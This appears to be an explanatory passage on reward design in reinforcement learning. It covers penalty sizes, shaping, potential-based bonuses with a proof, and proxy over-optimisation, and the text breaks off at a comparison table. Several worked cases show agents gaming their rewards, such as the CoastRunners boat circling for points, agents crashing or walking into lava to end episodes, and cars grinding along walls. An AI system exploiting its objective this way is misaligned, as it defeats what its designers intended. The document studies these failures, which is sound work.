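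In the racing example, a schedule might begin with a fixed penalty of 0.5. The novice then earns 75 points by driving and none by parking, so it keeps driving and improves, probably by learning to grind. If the designer later raises the penalty to 3, clean driving earns 297, grinding 260 and parking still nothing. The agent now has a reason to stop grinding and no reason to park, although the same coefficient would have made a novice park. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), which raises its penalties linearly from zero, finds that this makes training less sensitive to their exact values. But a schedule removes only the upper limit imposed by the novice, and the final coefficient must still be high enough to stop grinding.

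An agent may also handle some parts of a course better than others. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that on the hardest ground, such as stepping stones and balance beams, a walking robot trained from scratch tends to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. *TORCS Corkscrew Challenge*, an informal account of training an agent in the TORCS racing simulator, describes a car that drove normally for one or two kilometres and then stopped before a difficult bend. The agent lost 440 points if it crashed at the worst bend, 2,400 metres into the lap, while standing still for 150 steps ended the run with a loss of 10.

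Suppose the car gets through the bend with probability q and earns V points afterwards. Driving on is better than stopping if qV − 440(1 − q) > −10. The agent's success rate at the bend was about 35%, so the expected reward from the rest of the lap had to exceed about 790 points. At a success rate of 90%, the threshold would have been only 38. The account attributes the parking to a heavier crash penalty, but the earlier penalty was a flat 500 points, which is more than the agent now lost by crashing at that bend. The agent's chance of getting through the bend mattered at least as much as the coefficient did.

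Another remedy is to penalize parking itself. If each of the 100 parked steps carries a penalty of 1 point, the total reward for parking is −100, and the fixed penalty must reach 4, rather than 2, before the novice in the example stops driving. The driving simulator in *SceneFactory* (2026) applies an idle penalty of 0.05 whenever a car moves at less than a metre per second, to discourage agents from learning to stop and wait. Its collision penalty is 6.

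### Why behaviour jumps at an edge

Each policy's return falls linearly as c rises, starting at P(π) and dropping by N(π) for each unit of c. The agent's best policy is the one with the highest return at the chosen c. Grinding starts 20 points above clean driving but falls much faster. With a fixed penalty of 1, grinding earns 300 and clean driving 299. At 1.1, grinding earns 298 and clean driving 298.9, so a 10% increase in the coefficient reduces the best policy's contact from twenty steps to one.

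Changing c affects the best policy only if c passes the crossing point. A designer who tries 0.2, 0.5 and 1 will see twenty steps of contact each time and may conclude that the penalty doesn't work.

*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) describes the geometry behind this. In a decision problem with finitely many states and actions, each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected totals for each reward term. If policies may choose actions at random, these points fill a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners. A weighted sum of the terms is highest at a corner or, for certain exact weights, along a whole side. As the weights change, the optimum stays at one corner for a while and then switches to another.

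A real track allows many policies between clean driving and grinding along the wall, since the car can lean on the wall at one bend and brake for the next. Each bend then has its own break-even coefficient, so behavior changes in several smaller steps as the coefficient varies. Exploration and imperfect training make these steps less sharp. The largest single change occurs when all the bends are alike, or when the alternative to driving is not driving at all.

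### Behaviour that no coefficient produces

Sometimes the lower bound on the penalty exceeds the upper bound, so no value works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a designer wants a car to race assertively without being rough. Over ten seconds, a timid car covers 280 metres and never touches another car, a rough one covers 320 metres with twenty steps of contact, and an assertive one covers 295 metres with ten. The assertive policy beats the rough one only if c is at least (320 − 295)/10 = 2.5, and beats the timid one only if c is at most (295 − 280)/10 = 1.5. The agent will therefore be rough if c is below 2 and timid if it is above 2.

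On a graph of progress against contact, the assertive policy lies below the straight line that joins the other two. The midpoint of that line is at ten steps of contact and 300 metres of progress, which is 5 metres more than the assertive car manages. An agent could average this by tossing a coin before each race to decide whether to drive timidly or roughly. The weighted sum depends only on averages, so it ranks this agent above the assertive driver, even though the designer would prefer assertive driving in every race.

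Researchers who study problems with several objectives have names for the two groups of policies. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the Pareto front as every policy that no other policy equals or beats on all the objectives. The assertive policy is on the Pareto front if the three policies are the only choices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses "convex hull" for the policies that are best for some set of weights, and the assertive policy is not among them. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example in which an agent picks one option from a list, and weighted sums never find some of the options on the Pareto front.

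Instead of adding the terms, Kubo and colleagues rank policies by a smoothed version of their worst shortfall from an ideal. If the ideal is 320 metres with no contact, and each step of contact counts as 2 metres, the worst shortfall is 40 for the timid car, 40 for the rough car and 25 for the assertive car. The assertive car ranks first of the three, although the sum would rank it last at the same weight. The coin-tosser would still do better, with a worst shortfall of 20, because this rule also compares averages. Kubo and colleagues prove that, under their smoothed rule, each set of positive weights leads to a single best combination of average totals, and that this combination changes continuously with the weights, without jumps. A designer can also limit contact directly, which a later section discusses.

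There can also be no penalty size that works because the penalty doesn't measure the right thing. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars whose size and exact position it could not observe. The arm lost 0.2 points for each step inside a pillar. After training, it passed within 9.6 millimetres of the pillars on average, and when the test pillars were 25 millimetres larger in radius, it reached the goal without a collision only 9.5% of the time.

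Hao then raised the penalty to 5 and to 10. At 5, the average clearance was practically unchanged at 9.9 millimetres. At 10, it was 17.3 millimetres, but most of the ten training runs at that setting still failed with the largest pillars, and the average success rate there was only 18%. Here c drops out of the inequality, because an arm that misses the pillar by a millimetre and one that misses by 5 centimetres both have zero contact. A contact penalty treats them the same, so the shorter path gets the higher reward. The modest gain at 10 may come from the pillars' small random movements, which occasionally cause a collision on a very close path.

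A penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar, with the collision penalty left at 0.2, gave a clearance of 47.9 millimetres and a success rate of 89.4% with the largest pillars, but it also made the paths about 19% longer. Despite the name "potential field", this is not potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Hao intended the penalty to change the optimal policy.

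### Speed bonuses and multipliers

When an agent drives too slowly, a designer may multiply the progress reward or add a bonus for speed. Either change also weakens the penalty relative to the rest of the reward. If the progress term is multiplied by m, the return becomes mP(π) − cN(π), and both ends of the workable penalty range are multiplied by m. In the example, doubling the progress reward moves the fixed-penalty range from 1.05–2 to about 2.1–4. With a penalty of 1.5, clean driving originally scores higher than grinding, by 298.5 points to 290. After the doubling, the same penalty leaves grinding ahead, by 610 to 598.5.

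A speed bonus can do this without looking like a multiplier. At ten steps a second, a car travelling along the track at v metres per second advances 0.1v metres per step. A bonus of 0.1 points per step for each metre per second of speed therefore equals the progress reward, so adding it doubles the reward for progress.

The TORCS account may include an example of this. A separate agent had reached 1,400 metres, but after further training with a speed multiplier of 2.5, it reached no more than 400 and drove into walls at 180 km/h. Restarted with a multiplier of 1.5, it reached 1,200 metres. But the restart also halved the size of the training updates. According to the account, the larger updates caused part of the collapse, so it is unknown how much the multiplier contributed.

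Shrinking the progress term acts like a heavier penalty. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) tested this with a simulated car that has to recover from a skid and avoid a collision. The standard weights were 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for progress. Raising the safety weight to 1.2 lowered the success rate, and so did cutting the progress weight to 0.1. These changes raised the ratio of safety weight to progress weight from 4 to 6 and 8, respectively. The paper suggests that too strong a safety penalty makes the car overly conservative. However, the success rate fell most after halving a third term, which rewarded stability, so it was more sensitive to that change than to either change in the balance between safety and progress.

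It also matters whether the bonus rewards speed along the track or speed in any direction. *MicroRacer* (2022), a simple racing environment for teaching, rewards speed in any direction and penalizes the car for leaving the track or going too slowly. Over time, the speed reward adds up to the distance travelled, not the distance advanced along the track. In ten seconds, a car that weaves at 32 m/s and advances 280 metres earns more speed reward than one that drives straight at 30 m/s and advances 300. On a wide enough track, a car could collect the reward by driving in circles.

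A designer might still reward speed because a real car could measure it by itself, without a map of the track. *Continuous-action Reinforcement Learning for Playing Racing Games* (2020) rewards the car's speed divided by its top speed for this reason. This reward doesn't specify a direction, so the designer relies on the walls of a narrow track to remove most of the opportunity to go the wrong way.

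### How discounting moves the edges

The totals so far have been undiscounted sums. A real agent discounts future rewards, so P and N should be discounted totals, which at γ = 0.98 effectively cover only about the next 50 steps. If progress and contact are both spread evenly over the ten seconds, discounting shrinks P and N in the same proportion and the edges stay where they were, but if progress comes before contact, or contact before progress, the edges move.

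In the corner example from the previous section, grinding gains 10 metres at once and loses 20 over the next ten seconds. If contact lasts for the first ten steps, the penalty needed to prevent grinding depends on the discount factor. With no discounting, the designer needs no penalty. At γ = 0.98, grinding appears to gain 1.3 metres, and the minimum fixed penalty is about 0.15 per step. At γ = 0.95, it appears to gain 6 metres, and the minimum penalty rises to 0.75. At γ = 0.9896, the designer again needs no penalty. A designer who changes the discount factor should therefore recalculate the penalty, even if the reward formula is the same.

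Discounting can also lower the upper limit on the penalty when the penalties come early and the reward comes late. Suppose a walking robot earns 6 points for being at its target after 100 steps, and the walk takes 50 steps, each with a penalty of c points. With no discounting, the walk is worthwhile until c reaches 0.12. At γ = 0.98, the final reward is worth only about 0.8 points at the start. If the robot sets off at once, the walk is worthwhile only when c is below about 0.025. If it waits and walks during the last 50 steps, the penalties are discounted more heavily, so the walk is worthwhile until c reaches about 0.07. Between these values, the robot does best to delay walking, and each extra step of delay reduces the walk's discounted penalty until it is nearly too late to start.

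*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) uses a task reward at the end of each episode and penalties throughout. The penalties are larger while the robot is walking. To counterbalance discounting, the paper adds a small penalty for waiting while far from the target.

### When crashing early is the best policy

Many simulators end the episode when the car crashes, which stops all future penalties and rewards. If those penalties would have outweighed the rewards, the agent gains by crashing.

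Suppose every step subtracts k points and a crash subtracts C. An agent that continues for T more steps loses a discounted total of k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which can never exceed k/(1 − γ), or 50k at γ = 0.98. If C is greater than 50k, crashing just to escape the step penalties never increases the return. If C is smaller and the episode has long enough to run, crashing does increase the return, unless the agent can expect enough reward from continuing to make up the difference.

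*Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a case. The car lost points in proportion to its distance from the centre of the lane. It lost 10 points for leaving the track, which also ended the episode. It learned to crash as quickly as possible. At γ = 0.98, an average lane penalty of more than 0.2 per step would be enough to cause this. The designers corrected it by adding a reward for speed, so the car could earn points by staying on the track. The speed reward also removed another easy solution, stopping in the middle of the lane.

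Hao's robot arm may have had the same incentive. In early trials a collision ended the episode, and the policy without the proximity penalty ended up colliding every time. The arm lost 0.05 points plus the distance to the goal at each step, but only 0.2 points for a collision, so an arm that could not yet reach the goal would have lost less by hitting a pillar quickly. Hao treats the collisions as a failure to learn and let the arm pass through the pillars in the main experiments.

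A constant reward or penalty at every step can make an agent prolong an episode or cut it short. *DERAIL* (2020) isolates this effect in a test problem with three states, where every step earns either +1 or −1 and the agent can end the episode early. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a similar result for idealised agents, which seek their own termination when rewards are negative and avoid it when they are positive. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses the effect on purpose by making all rewards negative in an aircraft-landing task, where the end of an episode usually means success.

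A reward can start out positive and turn negative later in the same episode. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, loses 0.1 for each unit of health lost and gains 0.1 for each unit recovered. Once it has completed most of the achievements, it can earn little except by recovering health, which it must first lose. Because the loss comes first, the discounted sum of the loss and gain is slightly negative with γ = 0.99.

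Walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty, and 69.0% of 10,000 test episodes ended this way. In 99.2% of those cases, the agent's food, water or energy was at two units or below just beforehand, so it was close to losing health. Lava ended 78.0% of the episodes in which the agent had already collected a diamond, one of the hardest achievements, and 64.2% of the others, in which at least one full point was still available. The agent seldom collected that point, and a reward it is unlikely to reach does little to keep it from ending the episode.

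When Naderi and colleagues added a 2-point penalty for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and became much better at the two hardest achievements. The penalty is large compared with the 0.9 points the agent loses when its health falls from nine units to zero. The incentive to end episodes early had kept the agent from getting the practice it needed.

An idle penalty helps to prevent parking, but it accumulates while the car idles and can also create an incentive to crash to end the episode. In *SceneFactory*, 120 steps of idling carry the same total penalty as a collision, before discounting. At γ = 0.98, the discounted idle penalty can never exceed 2.5 points, which is less than the collision penalty, so a car stuck in traffic would not gain by crashing. At γ = 0.995, the limit rises to 10 points, which is more than the collision penalty, so the car might gain by crashing.

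### How many crashes does a reward accept?

The comparison between driving and parking can also be turned round. Instead of asking which penalties make a given driver better than a parked car, we can take the penalty as given and ask how bad a driver could be and still beat the parked car. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, use this as a check on published rewards. They compare the return from a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash, and not driving at all. If a car completes a trip with probability p and otherwise crashes, the reward is indifferent between driving and staying put when

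p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(idle)

where G is the return from each outcome. Solving for p gives the crash rate at which driving breaks even, and the length of the trip converts this into kilometres per crash.

Suppose a car earns 10 points for completing a one-kilometre trip, loses 90 for crashing and gets nothing for staying parked. Although the penalty is nine times the reward, driving still has a higher expected reward than staying parked if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. If crashes happen halfway through the trip on average, a car at that threshold crashes once every 9.5 kilometres.

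Knox and colleagues applied this and seven other checks to rewards from earlier research on autonomous driving and found flaws in nearly all of them. The break-even crash rates were far higher than human drivers' actual crash rates.

The more recent reward in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a similar result. A simulated car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for each collision, and the episode continues after a collision. A car that collides once and still arrives earns 0.25, while a car that stays put earns 0. Staying put earns more only if the car would average more than one and a third collisions per completed trip.

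The trained car won't necessarily crash on every trip. Each collision still subtracts 0.75 points, so the car will avoid one if it can do so without losing much progress. The check by Knox and colleagues identifies which drivers would score higher by driving than by staying parked, and a skilled agent may drive much better than the worst of them. The check matters most when the agent can't avoid crashing, because the agent would still score higher by driving, whereas a person would leave the car at home.

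With a coefficient of 1 on progress, driving beats parking when P(π) − cN(π) is positive, that is, when the car covers more than c metres per unit of contact. If a designer would rather leave a real car parked unless it can go 500,000 kilometres between crashes, the matching penalty is 500 million points per crash. An untrained agent given that penalty from the start would learn to stay parked. In simulation, where crashes hurt nobody, researchers use penalties small enough for an agent to learn from, but these are far too small to reflect how much people mind a crash on the road.

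## Why do bonuses for progress produce endless loops, and what prevents them?

If an agent earns reward for approaching a goal and loses none for moving away, it can keep collecting reward by approaching, retreating and approaching again for as long as the run lasts. Potential-based shaping prevents this by subtracting reward when the agent retreats, and a theorem from 1999 guarantees that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal. The theorem guarantees nothing about the speed of learning, and it does not help in choosing a penalty that expresses a real preference.

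### Three agents that found a loop

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal but received no penalty for riding away from it. It rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Each lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer to a distant goal, which earns the bonus, and then takes it the same distance back without a penalty.

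*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a case much like Murphy's football example, in which a robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course and get no direct reward for progress round it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

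That margin is fairly small. In runs of equal length, a finishing bonus worth more than a fifth of the average human score would have put the average human ahead of the boat. But the boat's score keeps growing as long as it circles, so a longer run would have required a larger bonus.

### When a loop is worth more than the goal

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, gives a small example with a bicycle. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal pays 100. To help the agent learn, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. Two moves forward and two back now earn

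2 × 3 + 2 × 0 − 4 × 1 = +2

and leave the bicycle where it started. Without discounting, fifty loops earn as much as the goal, and the agent can then do fifty more. If the run has no time limit, no finite reward for reaching the goal is large enough, because the agent always gains by doing another loop first. If the designer also deducts 3 points for each move away from the goal, the loop earns 6 − 6 − 4 = −4. The bonuses cancel and only the cost of the four moves remains.

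Discounting limits what a loop can earn. If one loop takes L steps and has a discounted total of C, repeating it forever is worth C/(1 − γᴸ). In Klassen's example, endless looping is worth about 51 points at γ = 0.99. A bicycle four moves from the goal can earn about 103 by riding straight there, so it rides to the goal. At γ = 0.999, looping is worth about 500 and the direct ride about 106, so the bicycle loops. A higher discount factor makes the problem worse here, although it could make the racing car that ground along walls drive better.

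Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*) tested a one-sided bonus on simulated agents that had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the single gap in a line of wall or lava. The bonus rewarded every reduction in the distance to the goal but did not penalise increases. Over any closed loop the increases and reductions are equal, so each loop earns a bonus for half of the total change in distance. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns. Repeating this forever at γ = 0.99 earns about 2 points, comparable with the return from reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

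A designer can also limit how often an agent can earn a bonus. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes agents that travel through street-level photographs of real cities. In the experiments with shaping, an agent within 200 metres of its goal earned an early reward at each location, but only once per location and only while it was getting closer to the goal. This stops the agent from circling the goal to collect rewards, though a longer route could still earn slightly more than a shorter one. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that milestone bonuses in general cannot accumulate if each is awarded only once, but they can still change which route the agent prefers.

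### The potential-based form

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of a bonus that avoids both problems. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. This can be any function of the state, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives, on top of the original reward,

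F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. In the bicycle example, without discounting, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for successive positions produce the 3 points for each move forward and the 3-point deduction for each move back.

Adding up the shaping rewards along a path shows why loops stop paying. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign. After T steps, the discounted total is

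γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

and all the potentials in between have cancelled. If the run goes on forever and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot change the state it started in.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single loop can still earn a little. Suppose the agent is in a state with a potential of −1, one step from the goal, where the potential is 0. Stepping straight to the goal earns 1 point of shaping reward. If the agent first makes a four-step loop, with γ = 0.99, the loop earns 0.039 points. But the agent then earns the point at the goal four steps later, when discounting has reduced it to 0.961, so the total is still 1.

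### Proof from the Bellman equation

Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′, and R is the original reward. We subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again:

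Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

We can move Φ(s′) inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a′. Now write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the shaping reward included. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal values for the shaped task. In any state, Q̂ and Q* differ by Φ(s), which does not depend on the action. The action with the highest value is therefore the same in both tasks, so the two tasks have the same optimal policies.

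The same argument works for any fixed policy if we replace the maximum with the policy's own choice of action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this to show that potential shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and so preserves their order. A nearly optimal policy therefore stays nearly optimal, which matters because training rarely finds an exact optimum.

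### Is this the only safe form?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in full. If a shaping reward cannot be written in potential-based form, then for some transition probabilities and some original reward, no policy that is optimal with the shaping is optimal without it.

Roughly speaking, without discounting, a bonus that doesn't add up to zero round every loop will mislead the agent in some task. If the bonus adds c points round a loop whose true reward is −c/2, the agent will circle when it shouldn't. If it subtracts c points round a loop whose true reward is c/2, it will deter the agent from circling when it should. If the bonus adds up to zero round every loop, its total between two states is the same whichever route the agent takes, so we can write it as a difference of potentials.

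The converse concerns a guarantee that holds for every task, so a bonus that isn't potential-based can still be safe in a particular one. Klassen's one-sided 3-point bonus is not potential-based, yet at γ = 0.99, with a goal worth 100 points, riding straight to the goal was still better than looping. A designer who knows enough about the task can use such a bonus safely, but has to check the numbers, as when finding the workable range of a penalty. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that when the designer has only partial knowledge, such as that the agent can't jump between distant states, potential shaping can remain the only extra reward guaranteed to be safe.

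### Why the theorem cannot set a wall penalty

Multiplying a potential Φ by any constant gives another potential, so the coefficient of a potential-based term can take any value without changing which policies are optimal. This is convenient for a shaping reward, but it makes potential-based terms useless as penalties that express a real preference.

Suppose a designer tries to turn a wall penalty into potential-based shaping by giving the car a potential of −100 while it touches a wall and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.98, the car loses 98 points when it first touches the wall, gains 2 for each further step of contact and gains 100 when it leaves. The discounted total is zero however long the contact lasts, so if grinding along the wall was the best policy before, it still is. An ordinary wall penalty makes clean driving optimal because the car never recovers the lost points, but the designer must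 still choose the penalty's coefficient by some other means.

### Is a progress reward potential-based?

If Φ is the distance along the track, the progress reward used by the racing agents is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This is the potential-based form without γ. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, notes that people who use potential-based shaping sometimes skip the discount. When γ = 1 there is no difference, and a car that reverses gives back what it gained. When γ is below 1, we can split the progress reward as

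Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is potential-based, so it doesn't change how policies rank. The remaining term gives a reward at every step in proportion to how far round the track the car is. An agent trained on discounted progress therefore maximises a weighted average of its future positions, with most of the weight on the near future. This also explains why a low discount factor can favour grinding along a wall.

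The racing agents need this leftover term because progress is their only reward. They get no separate reward for a fast lap, so the progress reward defines their task. The exact form would add no preference of its own, and every policy would have the same return, including one that keeps the car parked.

The leftover term also means that some loops give a positive total reward. At γ = 0.98, an agent that could move 5 metres forward and 5 metres back on alternate steps would earn about 2.5 points over an endless run, while parking would earn nothing. An agent that can drive would still do better by continuing forward at 5 metres a step, which earns 250. The track is also a loop, and the designer wants the car to go round it, so the distance has to keep increasing across the finish line. If it reset to zero there, the car would lose a whole lap's reward each time it crossed.

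### GT Sophy's passing bonus

Wurman and colleagues added a bonus for passing because their agent tended to follow fast opponents. If the bonus had rewarded only gaining ground, the agent could have collected it repeatedly by passing, dropping back and passing again, a loop like the bicycle's. They therefore made the bonus symmetric, so that losing ground is penalized. At each step, the bonus equals the change in the agent's position relative to each opponent, in metres, for opponents from 40 metres ahead to 20 metres behind. They explain that the penalty removes positive reward loops and encourages the agent to defend its place.

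If GT Sophy goes from 10 metres behind an opponent to 10 metres ahead, it earns 20 points before the coefficient is applied, and it loses 20 if it drops back again. With GT Sophy's discount factor γ of 0.9896, a loss of 20 five seconds later counts for only about 12, so passing and dropping back is worth about 8. Repeating this every ten seconds forever is worth about 12.6, less than the 20 for passing once and staying ahead.

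Like the progress reward, the passing bonus is a difference of potentials without γ, apart from small effects at the edges of the range it covers. If following the opponent earned the most under the original reward, an exactly potential-based bonus could not have made passing optimal. Leaving out γ gives the agent a lasting reason to be in front, because the bonus then amounts to a small reward at every step for its lead over the opponent.

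Exceptions to such a rule can bring loops back. Wurman and colleagues switched off the passing bonus in the first and last chicanes at Sarthe so that their agent, GT Sophy, could not earn it by cutting corners. In principle, a car could drop behind an opponent in a chicane without losing any passing bonus, then earn points by passing on the next straight. It would still lose progress by slowing down, and they do not report that GT Sophy used this loop.

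### Bonuses that depend on history

Some bonuses depend on more than the current state. For example, researchers often reward an agent for novelty, such as reaching places it has seldom visited or seeing things it can't predict. These rewards, known as intrinsic motivation, help the agent explore when the original reward is rare, but they can also distract it. Forbes and colleagues describe agents that became "addicted" to a screen showing random images, because the next image was always unpredictable.

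The simplest remedy is to reduce the bonus's coefficient to zero during training. Policy-invariant explicit shaping does this, which removes the distortion by the end but also the guidance. Other researchers have extended the potential-based form. For instance, the guarantee still holds if the potential changes over time. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving a potential during training, with guidance from AI models that process images and text. The guarantee also holds if the potential is inaccurate.

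The proof is easy to extend incorrectly. A method from 2015 was meant to convert any reward that depends on a state, an action and the next state into a potential-based one. In 2022, a team that included the method's lead author proved that the method preserves the best choice only for the first action of a run, and that later actions may be worse under the original reward.

Forbes and colleagues propose giving the bonus until the last step of the run, then deducting all of it, scaled up to undo the discounting. At γ = 0.98, a 1-point bonus given 50 steps before the end results in a 2.75-point deduction. After discounting, the bonuses and the deduction sum to zero in every run, so the bonus cannot change which policies are optimal. The proof requires each bonus to depend only on what the agent has done so far, which covers most novelty rewards but excludes some that depend on future actions.

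The delay is deliberate because the bonus can guide the agent only until the agent learns that it will later lose all of it. But the large deduction can teach the agent, for a while, that states near the end of a run are bad, which is unhelpful if the goal is there. Forbes and colleagues reduce this effect by subtracting the average bonus at each step. They also describe a more general version that lets the designer spread the deductions over earlier steps. In two small grid worlds, their methods kept agents from settling on a worse policy and in some cases sped up training.

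### Shaping as a first guess

Potential-based shaping does not change the best policy, but it changes what the agent tries first. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) describes this effect exactly for Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimated returns for each state and action. The paper compares a learner that receives the shaping reward and starts from estimates Q₀(s, a) with one that receives no shaping reward and starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

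After each step, a learner corrects its estimate by a fraction of its error, which is the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, minus the current estimate. The shaped learner's error includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because shaping adds that term to the reward. The other learner's error includes the same term because its estimates start out higher by Φ(s). Its estimate for the next state contributes γΦ(s′), and its current estimate contributes −Φ(s). The two errors are therefore equal at the first step. Equal errors produce equal corrections, so the errors stay equal as long as the learners have the same experiences. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The usual rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between the actions' estimates, so the two learners also behave alike.

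A potential is therefore an initial estimate of how good each state is. Wiewiora warns that if these estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. It grows only polynomially if the estimates are optimistic and the task is deterministic.

The natural choice of potential is the optimal value of each state, if the designer can estimate it. Each optimal action then earns a shaped reward of zero on average, and every other action earns less. This choice can still fail if the agent's initial estimates are unsuitable. Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested it on a 25 × 25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were all 0, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. With estimates of 1, every action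 turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all. With estimates of −1, a poor action can look better than untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it.

Müller and Kudenko suggest correcting for this by adding a constant to the potential, since a constant doesn't change how the potential ranks states. But the potential of a final state must stay at zero, so the shift can wrongly encourage the agent to end the run or discourage it from doing so.

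When potentials are positive, a small improvement can earn a negative shaping reward. Suppose the potential is a car's distance round a racetrack in metres, and γ = 0.98. A car that is 3,000 metres round the track and advances 5 metres in one step would receive 0.98 × 3,005 − 3,000, or about −55 points. To break even, it would have to advance about 61 metres in that step, which lasts a tenth of a second. The optimal policy would be unaffected, but the agent would get little immediate encouragement to drive forward.

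### Endings, walls and limited views

If a run stops after N steps, the shaping total includes γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the agent finishes. After 50 steps at γ = 0.98, a final state with a potential of 10 adds 3.6 points, so an agent might go there instead of doing its task. Setting the final potential to zero removes this incentive. Müller and Kudenko also set it to zero when a time limit cuts off a run. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential at the time limit, because the task itself has not ended and the learning algorithm can estimate what would have followed. With a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the final shaping term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

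Setting the potential to zero at the end of every run can encourage failure during learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used potentials that ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and stepping into lava ended the run. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava raised the potential from about −0.5 to 0, which gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Stepping into lava is never optimal, because the shaping total is the same whether a run ends in lava or at the goal, and only reaching the goal earns the original reward. But an agent that has not yet found the goal has no experience of that reward. With a potential based on straight-line distance, agents died in lava more than twice as often early in training.

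Straight-line distance also ignores obstacles, so it can draw an agent towards a wall or a strip of lava instead of the gap. In the lava task, agents with a potential based on straight-line distance did not learn detectably faster than agents without shaping. A potential based on the length of the shortest open path did speed up learning.

In the task with a wall, when the agent could see only a 5 × 5 area, some runs got stuck in loops and never learned, even with the better, shortest-path potential. One possible cause was the small positive reward that an agent earns for standing still when its potential is negative. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that standing still brought a small penalty instead, but some agents still looped, so this reward cannot be the whole explanation. The potential also depended on the agent's position in the full map, which the agent couldn't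 see, so its neural network had to predict rewards from incomplete information. Wiewiora's learners do not have this difficulty because they keep a separate table entry for every state.

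## Does optimising a proxy harder make the outcome worse?

Optimising a proxy harder can make the outcome worse if some other policy earns more proxy reward than the one the designer wants. The agent then often improves for a while before it gets worse, as optimisation replaces good behaviour with behaviour that scores higher on the proxy. Optimising harder can mean training for longer, using a larger neural network or giving the agent finer control over its actions.

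### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

In the invented ten-second drives from the section on penalty size, suppose the designer's true objective is metres of progress minus 3 points for each step in contact with a wall, but the proxy deducts only 0.5 points per step.

| Behaviour | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A novice's attempt to drive | 75 | −50 |
| Clean driving | 299.5 | 297 |
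| Grinding along the wall | 310 | 260 |

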